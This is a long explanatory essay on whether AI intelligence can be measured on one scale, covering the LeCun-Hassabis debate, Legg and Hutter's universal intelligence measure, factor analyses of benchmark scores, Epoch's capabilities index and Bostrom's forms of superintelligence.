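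With two fibres there are 2 × 2 = 4 patterns. A task assigns a yes or a no to each pattern, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible tasks. With ten fibres there are 1,024 patterns and 2¹⁰²⁴ tasks, a number with 309 digits. With a million fibres, the number of patterns has about 301,000 digits, and the number of tasks is 2 raised to the number of patterns.

A human brain has very roughly 10¹⁴ connections between neurons. If 32 bits are enough to describe each connection, 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits describe them all, so there are at most 2 to the power of 3.2 × 10¹⁵ different brains. Even if each brain performed a different task, they would cover almost none of the tasks, because the exponent for the number of brains has 16 digits and the exponent for the number of tasks has about 301,000.

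The arithmetic is correct, but it applies equally to every finite machine. A computer that stored one bit on each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe would have an exponent of 81 digits and would fall short by nearly as much. So this can't be evidence that people are more specialised than an AI could be. Besides, almost all of the tasks counted are lists of yeses and noes with no pattern, which nobody would want to perform.

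In a second, more telling thought experiment from the same interview, a surgeon cuts a baby's optic nerve and inserts a device that shuffles the fibres, always in the same way. The signal still carries all the same information. LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because neurons in the visual cortex connect mostly to their neighbours and rely on neighbouring fibres to carry neighbouring parts of the scene. In this respect the brain is specialised in a way that the simplest kind of artificial neural network is not. That network connects every input to every unit in the next layer, so it would learn equally well with or without the shuffling.

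Hassabis answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with *universal* intelligence, which means doing well in every environment that a computer could simulate, and which nobody has. Hassabis conceded that any finite system must specialise to some degree in what it learns. By "general" he meant that the brain is approximately a *Turing machine*, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and so could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. As for chess, he found it amazing that people had invented the game at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

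LeCun and his co-authors took up this reply two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They say that even if brains are approximately Turing machines, which they don't think is obvious, real people with limited memory, time and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The two sides are largely addressing different questions, because Hassabis denies that the problems people can solve are limited in principle, while LeCun asserts that they are limited in practice. With unlimited time and paper, the former world champion Magnus Carlsen could work out a perfect game of chess, but with a clock running he loses to a cheap computer.

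Goldfeder and colleagues also propose a new goal to replace AGI. They define *superhuman adaptable intelligence* as the capacity to adapt so as to exceed people at any task people can do, and to adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how fast a system learns new skills, because the list of skills to test would keep growing. They expect specialised systems to outperform general ones, and cite the "no free lunch" theorems, which say that no learning method beats any other when we average over all possible problems. For example, if every sequence of 0s and 1s is equally likely, then after 0, 1, 0, 1 the next digit is as likely to be 0 as 1, and no learner can guess it better than chance. A learner can do well only by assuming that some kinds of problem are more likely than others. Goldfeder and colleagues would therefore use different AIs to fold proteins and to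 fold laundry.

The proposal still has the problem of weights. Speed of learning is on a ratio scale, but one system may learn chess in an hour and cooking in a month while another does the reverse. To rank them, someone has to decide which skill matters more, and Goldfeder and colleagues leave the definition of a useful task to others. They also allow that one system could match the specialists if it had specialised parts and sent each task to the right one. Such a system would look like a generalist to its users.

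### One formula for every mind

The most serious attempt at a single number that would apply to any mind comes from Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, and Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the idea that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An *agent* is anything that acts and receives information in return, and an *environment* is anything it can interact with, such as a game, a maze or a stock market. The environment also pays out rewards, which tell the agent how well it is doing and never add up to more than 1. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

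Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that simulates it. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and each additional bit halves the weight.

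Legg and Hutter define an agent's intelligence as its average success in all possible environments, with simple environments counting for more. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter favour the simple ones because intelligent people prefer simple explanations. For example, most of us would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 gives the same four numbers and then 58.

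The measure ranks simple cases sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low, and so does Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, because it can only play chess. An agent that keeps a table of which actions have been rewarded scores higher than either, and one that also remembers its previous action scores higher still. AIXI, Hutter's mathematically ideal agent, scores highest, but no real computer could run it. Legg and Hutter don't know where people would rank, but they think we may not score much higher than some learning programs, because so much of the brain is specialised for processing input from our own senses.

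The formula depends on an arbitrary choice. The length of a program depends on the programming language or, in the theory, on the *reference machine* that runs it. Suppose environment A takes 10 bits to describe on one machine and environment B takes 13. An agent that earns 0.5 in A and nothing in B then scores four times as much as an agent that earns nothing in A and 1 in B. On a second machine, A takes 12 bits and B takes 8, so the second agent scores 32 times as much as the first. The lengths on two machines can't differ by more than the length of a program that translates between them, but a 100-bit translator allows the weights to differ by a factor of about 10³⁰.

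In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Hutter and his student Jan Leike proved that for any agent a computer could run, including one that does nothing, there is a reference machine on which it scores as close as you like to the maximum. For example, a machine could put 99.9 per cent of the weight on an environment that gives the full reward to an agent that does nothing, and no reward to an agent that does anything else. Doing nothing then scores at least 0.999, and no agent can beat it by more than a thousandth. Another machine can give AIXI a score near zero by putting most of the weight on an environment that punishes whatever AIXI does first. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

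Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these machines are contrived, and a natural machine might give sensible answers. Legg and Joel Veness tested this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). They used a very simple programming language as the reference machine, tested agents on randomly chosen programs, and found that the agents they expected to be more intelligent scored higher. Small changes to the language made no real difference. The result is mildly encouraging because this was the first and only machine they had tried. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. We could require a natural machine to have a short translator to some machine we already trust, but then we would have to justify trusting that one.

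Even on a natural machine, the measure gives most of its weight to very simple tests. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but those at or below 100 bits almost completely determine an agent's score. A hundred bits is about twelve characters of ordinary text, which is too short to state the rules of chess in any normal programming language, so an agent's ability to do something as complex as running a hospital would hardly affect its score.

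Like Model X, the measure gives a definite number that depends on weights somebody has to choose. Any reasonable weights will put a learning program above a random one, but the ranking of two capable minds with different strengths may well depend on which weights are chosen.

### Better at everything

The main reply to the profile view is that some comparisons don't depend on how the abilities are weighted. Suppose a person scores 5 for mathematics and 5 for handling objects. An AI that scores 9 for both has a total of 9 whatever the weights are, and the person's total is always 5. The weights do matter if the AI scores 9 for mathematics and 2 for handling objects. If mathematics has a weight of *w* and handling objects has the rest, the AI's total is 9*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 + 7*w*. That is more than 5 if *w* is more than 3/7, or about 43 per cent, and less than 5 if *w* is less, so there is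 no fact about whether the person or this AI is more intelligent until someone chooses *w*.

The AI that scores 9 on both abilities is ahead however we combine the scores, as long as doing better at something counts in its favour. An ordinal scale for each ability is enough, because we only need to know who is better at mathematics and who is better with objects. The profile view therefore undermines close rankings, and rankings of minds with very different strengths, but it still makes sense to say that one mind is better across the board.

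The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker objects, in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters* on his website, that "smarter than humans in every way" is circular because it leaves "smarter" undefined. We can avoid the circularity by replacing the word with a list of abilities: "better than people at proving theorems, at diagnosing illness, at persuading voters", and so on. Most people who worry about superintelligence have this in mind.

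We need a list of abilities, and it can't include everything. Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent is better than another in every environment a computer could simulate, because for any agent there is some environment that rewards exactly what that agent would do and punishes everything else. So a superior AI has to be superior in the abilities that matter, and people may disagree about which those are. The longer the list, the harder it is to be ahead on all of it. If an AI had a 99 per cent chance of beating us at each ability, independently, it would beat us at all of ten abilities about 90 per cent of the time and at all of a hundred about 37 per cent of the time. If an AI is ahead on every ability on a list, a longer list may include some where we are ahead, but we can't be ahead on all of it, because the AI would still be ahead on the original entries.

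This is enough to answer Kelly's claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Kelly makes the comparison himself when he predicts that AIs will exceed us in many dimensions but that "no one entity will do all we do better". That prediction could be true or false, so it is meaningful to ask whether an entity does all we do better.

Kelly bases the prediction on two claims. Every design involves trade-offs, and after 200 years of industry no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. Trade-offs limit what a system can do with given resources, but one system can still beat another at several things at once. A new laptop beats a 1985 desktop computer at calculation, storage and graphics, although a chip built only for graphics would beat the laptop at graphics. Similarly, a machine could be better than us at everything without being the best possible at everything. The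 record of physical machines is better evidence for the prediction. But Kelly grants that machines taken together do beat us at physical feats, and a single AI system could combine many specialised programs more easily than a single machine could combine a crane and a sewing machine.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a similar prediction for a different reason. They call human thinking *familiar intelligence* and expect AI to be *strange intelligence*, which combines superhuman ability in some fields with subhuman ability in others, and brilliant insights with mistakes that few people would make. Octopuses are strange to us, but they have to find food and mates, as we do. AI differs from us in structure and history, and its makers gave it its goals. They think we will probably keep some strengths that AI lacks as long as its structure differs from ours.

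In Chilson and Schwitzgebel's best example, researchers change a picture in ways no person would notice, and an image-recognition program mislabels it completely. Critics took such errors as proof that these programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that optical illusions fool people just as reliably, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. For the same reason, they say, a high IQ score doesn't show that an AI has the other abilities that usually go with one in a person.

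A difference in structure gives us reason to expect a different pattern of scores, but it doesn't imply that any of the AI's scores will be lower than ours. Even if one were lower, it wouldn't always matter. Suppose an AI scores 9 on ninety-nine abilities and 2 on the last, and people score 5 on all of them. If we take a weighted sum, people score higher only if the last ability has more than 4/7 of the total weight. Adding isn't always the right method, though, because some jobs need every ability at once. For example, a driver who can't see red lights is unsafe even if they are excellent at every other part of driving.

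An opponent can also look for a program's weak point. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur, won 14 of 15 games of Go against KataGo, a program that ordinarily beats the best professionals. He slowly encircled one of its groups of stones while drawing its play elsewhere on the board, a plan that a human player would have seen coming. Researchers had found this weakness by training another program to search for it.

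## What AI test scores show about one dimension or several

An AI model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the rest, although critics of the single-scale view expect an AI to be brilliant at some things and poor at others. Researchers have measured this correlation between benchmarks with factor analysis, a method psychologists use on human test scores. They treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test, and analyze a grid of scores with a row for every model and a column for every benchmark.

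The general factor explains more of the variance in AI test scores than in human ones, where it usually accounts for 40 to 60 per cent. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a figure of about 66 per cent for 591 models on 12 benchmarks. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found 75 per cent for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Krakauer found 90 per cent for 19 models on five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. In a set of eight benchmarks, Krakauer found that all 28 correlations between pairs of benchmarks were positive and averaged 0.82, against 0.61 among Spearman's schoolboys.

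### Old models and new ones

If we gave children aged five to fifteen a vocabulary test and a running race, the results would correlate strongly, because older children do better at both. Spearman adjusted his school rankings for age for this reason. Most studies of AI mix models from different years, and a 2025 model will outscore a 2019 one on almost any benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives this as one reason its benchmarks agree so well. The median correlation between two benchmarks' rankings is 0.73, and it is nearly as high when the benchmarks cover different subjects as when they cover the same one.

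Suppose that among models released in the same year, scores on five benchmarks are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 5 points. The average on every benchmark is 30 in the first year, 50 in the second and 70 in the third. If we pool equal numbers of models from the three years, any two benchmarks correlate at 0.91, and the first principal component captures 93 per cent of the variance. But if we know a model's year, its score on one benchmark doesn't help predict its score on another.

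To see how much of the real factor came from this effect, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed each model's distance above or below it. Release date alone accounted for 47 to 72 per cent of the variance in each benchmark. With the trend removed, the first component's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent, and all ten correlations stayed positive. The passage of time therefore explains only part of the general factor.

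Size probably explains much of the rest. Companies release large and small models in the same year, and the large ones do better at nearly everything. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 downloadable models on six benchmarks. The statistical model that best described the scores had one general factor plus a smaller factor for each benchmark. The general factor rose steeply and reliably with the number of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while most of the smaller factors hardly changed. This fits Kearns's view that the general factor largely reflects model size. Size thus seems to drive the AI general factor, whereas no such quantity is known for the human one.

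Hardy and colleagues also found that a general factor doesn't guarantee a dependable ranking. When they re-ranked the models by the general factor, adjusting for who had submitted each one and how it had been trained, only one of the forty or so models in the leaderboard's top 1 per cent stayed there, although about 90 per cent stayed in the top tenth. The single-scale view therefore holds for AI models in roughly the moderate form Scott Alexander defends for people. We can tell a strong model from a weak one, but we often can't tell which of two strong models is better.

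### Whether the general factor is shrinking

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer split the models by release date and found that the first component's share of the variance across four benchmarks declined over time. It fell from 92 per cent among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, to 80 per cent among seven from the next six months, and to 64 per cent among four released later. The last group includes the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer thinks that developers all took the same approach until 2024, training larger models on more data, and then began to specialise.

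Four models are too few to show this, and Krakauer acknowledges that the evidence for a second factor in the last group is only descriptive. When he randomly shuffled the scores of the seven models in the middle group, the first component explained 64 per cent or more of the variance in one shuffle out of twenty. With four models, shuffled scores would reach that level more often. His comparison on five benchmarks, with seven models in each group, is better evidence. In that comparison, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92 to 77 per cent between the first period and the second. But the older benchmarks were also becoming too easy, and when every model scores above 90 per cent, the remaining differences are mostly noise and the correlations fall.

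Krakauer also removed the general factor from the five benchmarks and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative. He read this as a trade-off, in which a model gets better at one skill by getting worse at another, but most of the pattern follows from the arithmetic of removing the factor. All five benchmarks count almost equally towards the general factor, so once it is subtracted, each model's leftover scores must add up to roughly zero. A high leftover score on one test has to be offset by low ones on others, which makes the correlations average about −0.25. Krakauer's average was −0.24. The positive correlations are more informative. Competition mathematics correlated with graduate science, and school arithmetic with programming, which suggests there are narrower abilities beneath the general one, as in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy for people.

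### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses the general factor to give each model a single score, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. The difficulty is that models rarely take the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who developed the method, had 179 models and 38 benchmarks but only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the grid. They assumed that every score follows one formula:

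score = σ(α(C − D))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the score is 50 per cent. A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and α that best fit all the known scores.

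Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande, a common-sense language test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The formula gives GPT-4 an expected score on WinoGrande of 1/(1 + e^(−1.60)), or 83 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for GPT-5 and for two imaginary benchmarks whose difficulty equals GPT-5's capability.

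| Benchmark | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (*D* = 0, α = 1) | 83% | 93% | 10 |
| Harder (*D* = 2.65, α = 1) | 26% | 50% | 24 |
| Harder and steeper (*D* = 2.65, α = 4) | 1.5% | 50% | 48.5 |

The difference in capability is 1.05 in every row, so the formula can compare models that have never taken the same test. It also explains why a small improvement can look enormous on one benchmark and trivial on another. The published index stretches and shifts the numbers so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

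One number per model predicts benchmark scores quite well, accounting for 81 per cent of the variance on average on benchmarks with more than 40 results. Ho and colleagues nevertheless say that capability can't really be one number, and the errors in their predictions support this. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a test of repairing software and worse on one of guessing where a photograph was taken, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse.

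### "Claudiness"

Greg Burnham, a researcher at Epoch AI, looked for a second dimension in the same data. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, he describes a first component that captures about half the variance and gives positive weight to every benchmark. The second component gives positive weight to computer use and office tasks, and negative weight to video understanding and the hardest mathematics problems. Burnham couldn't name this combination until a colleague said "it's Claude". The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and GPT-5 scored lowest.

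The second component is only about as large as the biggest one that random data might produce, so it may be due to chance. But it does match Anthropic's known emphasis on programming and office work, and Burnham uses it to ask what the first component is. In his "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on every task, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In his "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, and developers work on each one separately because customers want a model that does everything. Both worlds would produce a large general factor. Thomson raised the same problem about people a century earlier, showing that many small causes can produce the same pattern as a single one.

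The difference matters for predictions about superintelligence. In the deep world, a company that trains a model to be superhuman at mathematics and programming should find that it has also become better at law and medicine. In the contingent world, the company would have to pay to make the model superhuman in each field separately. Burnham leans slightly towards the contingent world, because Claude's skill at programming did not make it exceptional at advanced mathematics and because developers spend so much on specialised training data. But he also thinks they could keep raising every score by spending on such data for as long as they have the money.

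### People on the same axes

All of these studies compare models with one another. When people take the same tests, one dimension is no longer enough to describe the scores. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and do little better than guessing on graduate science questions, and many models have done the opposite. Epoch's formula can't fit this pattern, because if a person beats a model on one benchmark, the person's *C* must be higher, and the formula then predicts that the person will win on every other benchmark too.

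In August 2026, researchers extended the index to four abilities. They included nine groups of people, from average people to committees of experts, and treated each group as a single test-taker, like each AI model. Each benchmark draws on the four abilities in different proportions, which the researchers estimated from the scores. They then named each ability after the benchmarks that drew on it most. The version with four abilities predicted scores that had not been used to fit it far better than a version with one.

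| Ability | Typical tests | Best AI models against people, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract visual puzzles, simple physics from pictures | Above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate science questions, very hard mathematics | Above every group, including committees of experts |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software and freelance jobs | About level with skilled non-specialists |
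| Older question answering | Simple science and reading questions | People ahead, but the newest models had not taken these tests |

AI's lead in science is less impressive than it looks. The best model scored 81 per cent on one set of chemistry questions and experts scored 43, but even models from 2023 were above every group of people on the science axis. Broad, shallow knowledge helps on these questions, but few chemists have it, and doing research in chemistry is a different task.

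The data are also sparse. Only 6 per cent of the grid contained a score, and the average test-taker had about six scores. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of abilities. The researchers therefore assumed that experts are at least as good as non-specialists at everything, and that each new model in a family probably improves on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed people differently from the other six. In those four, the best models were still below average people at puzzles but were about to overtake every group on long jobs. The broad contrast between science questions and puzzles is probably sound, because it also appears in the raw scores, but we shouldn't put much weight on the exact positions.

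The researchers expected people to lose their lead at puzzles soon. Their main forecast, which extended the recent trend, was that models would reach expert level by spring 2027 and overtake the top performers by mid-2028. If they are right, a low score in one part of an AI's ability profile may only reflect a gap that developers have not yet closed, rather than a deep difference in structure.

### Similar totals, different mistakes

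A profile can also hide differences within a single ability. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models and eleven people a test of spatial working memory, in which the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes that can't contain one. People made mistakes because they forgot which boxes they had opened. When they could see a record of their moves, their score rose from 0.90 to 0.98 out of 1. The models had the full record from the start, yet several scored close to zero on the hard version with pictures. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a description in words that contained no new information.

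Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro tended to do worse on the same versions of the tests as people did. For the other eight models, the correlation with people's scores was near zero or negative. Eleven people is a small sample, but this is the kind of result that Chilson and Schwitzgebel's idea of strange intelligence predicts. There is also evidence that the general factor has limits. The models' average on the new tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks, but their scores on abstract picture puzzles correlated with that benchmark average at only 0.09. A battery made up mostly of knowledge, mathematics and programming would miss that ability.

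### Choosing the abilities in advance

Factor analysis misses any ability that all the test-takers have or all lack, whether they are models or people. Some researchers therefore start with a list of abilities and measure each one directly.

*A Definition of AGI* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. It awards up to 10 points for each of ten abilities based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human abilities, including mathematics, working memory, vision and speed. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories. The best models are now well ahead of both, so these totals are out of date.

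The ten separate scores are an ability profile, but the total again depends on how the abilities are weighted. If we left out long-term memory, GPT-5 would rise from 57 to 63 per cent. If we counted it as half of the total, with the other nine abilities sharing the rest, GPT-5 would fall to about 32 per cent. The method also can't show how far an AI is above us, because a model that is vastly better than any mathematician gets the same 10 points for mathematics as one that matches an educated adult.

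The ADeLe Team, who published their method in *Nature* in 2026, give each model a profile of abilities instead of a total score. They drew up 18 scales, for abilities such as attention, reasoning about quantities and knowledge of particular sciences, each with written criteria for how much of the ability a question demands. They rate every question on all 18 scales and then record how a model's success rate falls as each demand rises. A model's level on each scale depends on the questions it can answer, not on which other models took the test.

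The team tested 15 models and used their profiles to predict which questions they would get right on unfamiliar tasks. Given one question that a model had answered correctly and one that it had got wrong, the predictions gave the first a higher chance of being answered correctly 73 to 85 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. According to the scales, the questions in nine of the 14 benchmarks the team examined required none of the abilities the designers claimed to test. The name of a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to what it adds to the general factor in any of the factor studies above.

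### No scale with equal steps

Even when we agree that one model is better than another, we may not know how much better. Epoch AI describes its index as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. Gregory Lewis disputes this in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, the August 2026 essay that made the same criticism of IQ. The size of each step depends on the S-shaped curve in the formula, which Epoch's researchers chose by convention. Improving from 85 to 95 per cent on a benchmark counts as three times as large a gain in capability on this curve as improving from 50 to 60. If we use a straight line that stops at 0 and 100 instead, the two gains are equal. Ho and colleagues tried both the curve and the line, and the two fitted the data almost equally well.

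The choice between measures makes an even larger difference. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports a *time horizon*, the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Ho and colleagues found that they could predict it fairly well from their capability score, as e^(3.69*C* − 4.58) minutes. This formula gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. The two measures rank the models in much the same order, but between GPT-4 and GPT-5 the capability score rises by 1.05 units and the predicted time horizon grows 48-fold. The steady rise in the capability score therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon.

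Lewis argues that we can't tell from either graph which picture is right. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had 719. If every extra minute were an equal step in capability, this update would be a larger advance than all the progress in computing up to Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, the update was a step of 1.3, compared with about eight between one minute and 293. Lewis suggests that doublings are closer to the truth because people take exponentially longer as problems get harder for them. A child may need a hundred times as long as an adult to do a multiplication, but few of us would say the adult is a hundred times better at mathematics. But he doesn't think we can verify this either.

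His argument also applies to comparisons with people. On a set of very hard science questions, experts scored 81.2 per cent and the best model 94.6. The model leads by 13 points, makes less than a third as many mistakes, and has four times the odds of being right. All three descriptions are correct, but none measures how much better the model is at science. The test can't show a much larger lead, because only 5.4 points remain and people wrote the questions and knew the answers. To find out whether an AI is far above us, we need tasks with a higher ceiling, such as problems that nobody has solved.

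"Far above human" can be meaningful even without a scale that has equal steps because, as Lewis points out, we can often tell which of two gaps is larger without measuring either. For example, the United States is less democratic than Iceland, but the gap between the United States and North Korea is much larger. Similarly, we could ask whether an AI is further above the best living mathematician than that mathematician is above a good student. The answer might be clear in some fields and not in others, but it would never show that the AI was ten times as intelligent.

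## The case for a qualitative gap

An AI could be ahead of us in every ability and still think much as we do, only faster. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) called a human-like mind that merely runs fast *weak superhumanity*, and used *strong superhumanity* for something more than a gain in speed. He said strong superhumanity was hard to describe precisely, so he imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed. He doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight, though he thought it might if somebody cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

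The dog example shows that speed doesn't always help, but the gap between us and a superintelligence may not be like the gap between dogs and us. A person can keep notes and follow written instructions, which a dog can't, so a thousand extra years would be worth far more to a person. To expect strong superhumanity, we need a reason to think a mind could be better than ours in a way we couldn't match with extra time. Nick Bostrom tried to supply one in *Superintelligence*.

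### Speed, number and quality

Bostrom divides superintelligence into three forms. A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At 10,000 times our speed, it would do more than four years' work in an afternoon, enough to write a doctoral thesis. A dropped teacup would seem to take over an hour to reach the floor. At a million times our speed, a message to the other side of the world would seem to take about 19 hours, roughly as long as the flight takes us. Bostrom therefore expects very fast minds to be housed in the same building if they work together.

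A *collective superintelligence* is a large number of smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation. Bostrom imagines a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If a Newton or an Einstein appears once in every ten billion people, 700,000 of them would be alive there at once. Companies and scientific communities are modest versions of this. They do best on problems that people can divide into parts to solve and check separately, such as building a spacecraft.

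Bostrom defines a *quality superintelligence* as a mind at least as fast as a human one and "vastly qualitatively smarter". This definition doesn't explain much, so he compares us with other animals, some of which have larger brains than ours, and with people who lack a single ability. People with congenital amusia, for example, can't recognise or hum a simple tune, although they do normally at most other things. Bostrom infers that musical ability depends on dedicated brain circuits as well as general intelligence. There could be other abilities that nobody has, because no human brain contains the circuits for them, and a mind with such an ability might need no more computing power than we have.

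Bats have an ability that we lack, but we can do without their hearing because we can build sonar. Bostrom's argument requires that we also lack abilities as useful as language, and amusia can't show that we do.

He then distinguishes each form's *direct reach*, which is what it could do itself, from its *indirect reach*, which includes whatever it could do by first building something better. He thinks the three forms have the same indirect reach, because any of them could eventually build the others. We have the same indirect reach too if we can build any of them, although we would probably take longer.

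Speed, numbers and quality differ in their direct reach. Speed is best for long chains of steps that have to happen in order, and numbers are best for work that divides into parts. The 2014 reading-group post *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. One person working ten times as fast would find it ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one. Bostrom thinks quality has the greatest direct reach "in some vague sense", because there may be problems that no number of ordinary people could solve. He doubts, for example, that an office building full of hack writers could have matched *In Search of Lost Time*, which Marcel Proust wrote alone.

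Suppose a plan involves 40 yes-or-no decisions, and the merit of each depends on all the others. There are about 1.1 trillion possible plans. If a person can judge a complete plan in one second, a million people can judge them all in 13 days. With 200 decisions there are 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ plans, and everyone on Earth working together would need about 6 × 10⁴² years. They could find the best plan only if someone had an insight that ruled out nearly all the others at once. Bostrom suggests that some insights of this kind may be too deep or complicated for people to find or use. His candidates include some works of art, strategic decisions and scientific discoveries. He also speculates that philosophy progresses slowly because our brains are unsuited to it, though another explanation is that some of its questions have no answers.

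### Ten advantages of digital minds

AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces Bostrom's list of ten reasons a digital mind could outperform a biological one. The first five concern hardware and the other five software.

| Advantage | Human brain | Digital mind |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of parts | Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second | A processor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second |
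| Internal signals | At most 120 metres a second | Up to the speed of light, 300 million metres a second |
| Number of parts | Just under 100 billion neurons, inside a skull | Can fill a warehouse or more |
| Storage | Four or five items in mind at once; perhaps a billion bits in long-term memory | Both could be far larger |
| Reliability | Tires within hours and declines after some decades | Doesn't tire, and could have millions of sensors |
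| Editing | Experiments on living brains are difficult | Engineers can change the program and test the result |
| Copying | Each new person starts out helpless and knowing nothing | Exact copies, as many as the hardware can run |
| Shared goals | Members of a group want different things | Copies can all have the same goal |
| Shared memory | Teaching takes years | A billion copies could pool what they learned in the last hour |
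| New modules | Dedicated machinery for vision, language and social life | Could have it for engineering, programming and strategy too |

In the first two rows, digital parts run ten million times faster than biological ones and send signals 2.5 million times faster. Faster signals also allow a larger mind. For a signal to cross a brain and return within 10 milliseconds, the brain can't be more than about 60 centimetres across. Bostrom calculates that an electronic system with the same limit could be the size of a dwarf planet, roughly 1,000 kilometres across.

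A digital mind wouldn't necessarily think ten million times faster than we do, because matching one firing of a neuron may take many computer operations. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from If Anyone Builds It. If each firing took a thousand operations, one after another, a computer doing a billion operations a second would still be 10,000 times faster than a neuron that fires a hundred times a second. They present this as a bound on what hardware permits, not a prediction.

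### Seeing without effort

The last row of the table gives Bostrom's best argument for a difference in quality. Recognising a friend across a street feels easier than solving a school geometry problem, but it takes more computation. The eye delivers a flat, constantly changing pattern of light, and the brain has to work out which objects are there, how far away they are and which way they face. Vision feels easy because a large part of the brain is dedicated to it and works unconsciously. Bostrom thinks that music, language and dealing with other people also rely on dedicated machinery.

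We have no such machinery for engineering, programming or business strategy, because our ancestors did none of these things. In these fields we reason slowly and consciously, a few items at a time. A digital mind could have dedicated machinery for each of them, and an engineering problem might then be as easy for it as recognising a friend is for us.

Yudkowsky had proposed something similar for programming. In *What is a codic cortex?* (May 2000), he said he meant an exact analogy with the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes what we see. The visual cortex picks out edges, then shapes, then objects, and a "codic cortex" would likewise notice small features of a program before larger ones. It wouldn't decide what the program should do, just as the visual cortex doesn't decide where to walk.

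Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, illustrates the idea with an example. A blue cup looks blue in both yellow and red light, although different light reaches the eye, because the brain corrects for the lighting without our noticing. Two programs can likewise compute the same thing in different ways. In the Fibonacci sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, each number is the sum of the two before it. One program starts at the beginning and adds its way along. Another finds the 30th number by working out the 29th and the 28th separately, each of those from the two before it, and so on down to 1. The programs look different, and a student may need several minutes to see that they always give the same answer. A mind with a codic cortex would see it at a glance, as we see that the cup is blue.

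Kaj Sotala, a researcher then associated with Yudkowsky's institute, also explains why specialisation works. A general-purpose method has to search through an enormous number of possible solutions, whereas a specialised one can use the regularities of its field. Faces, for example, nearly always have two eyes above a nose. He concludes that a mind able to design its own specialised parts might eventually outperform biological minds in any field, even on hardware no better than a brain. Specialised parts would help less in fields with few regularities, which may include business strategy, because a pattern that everybody notices soon stops being profitable.

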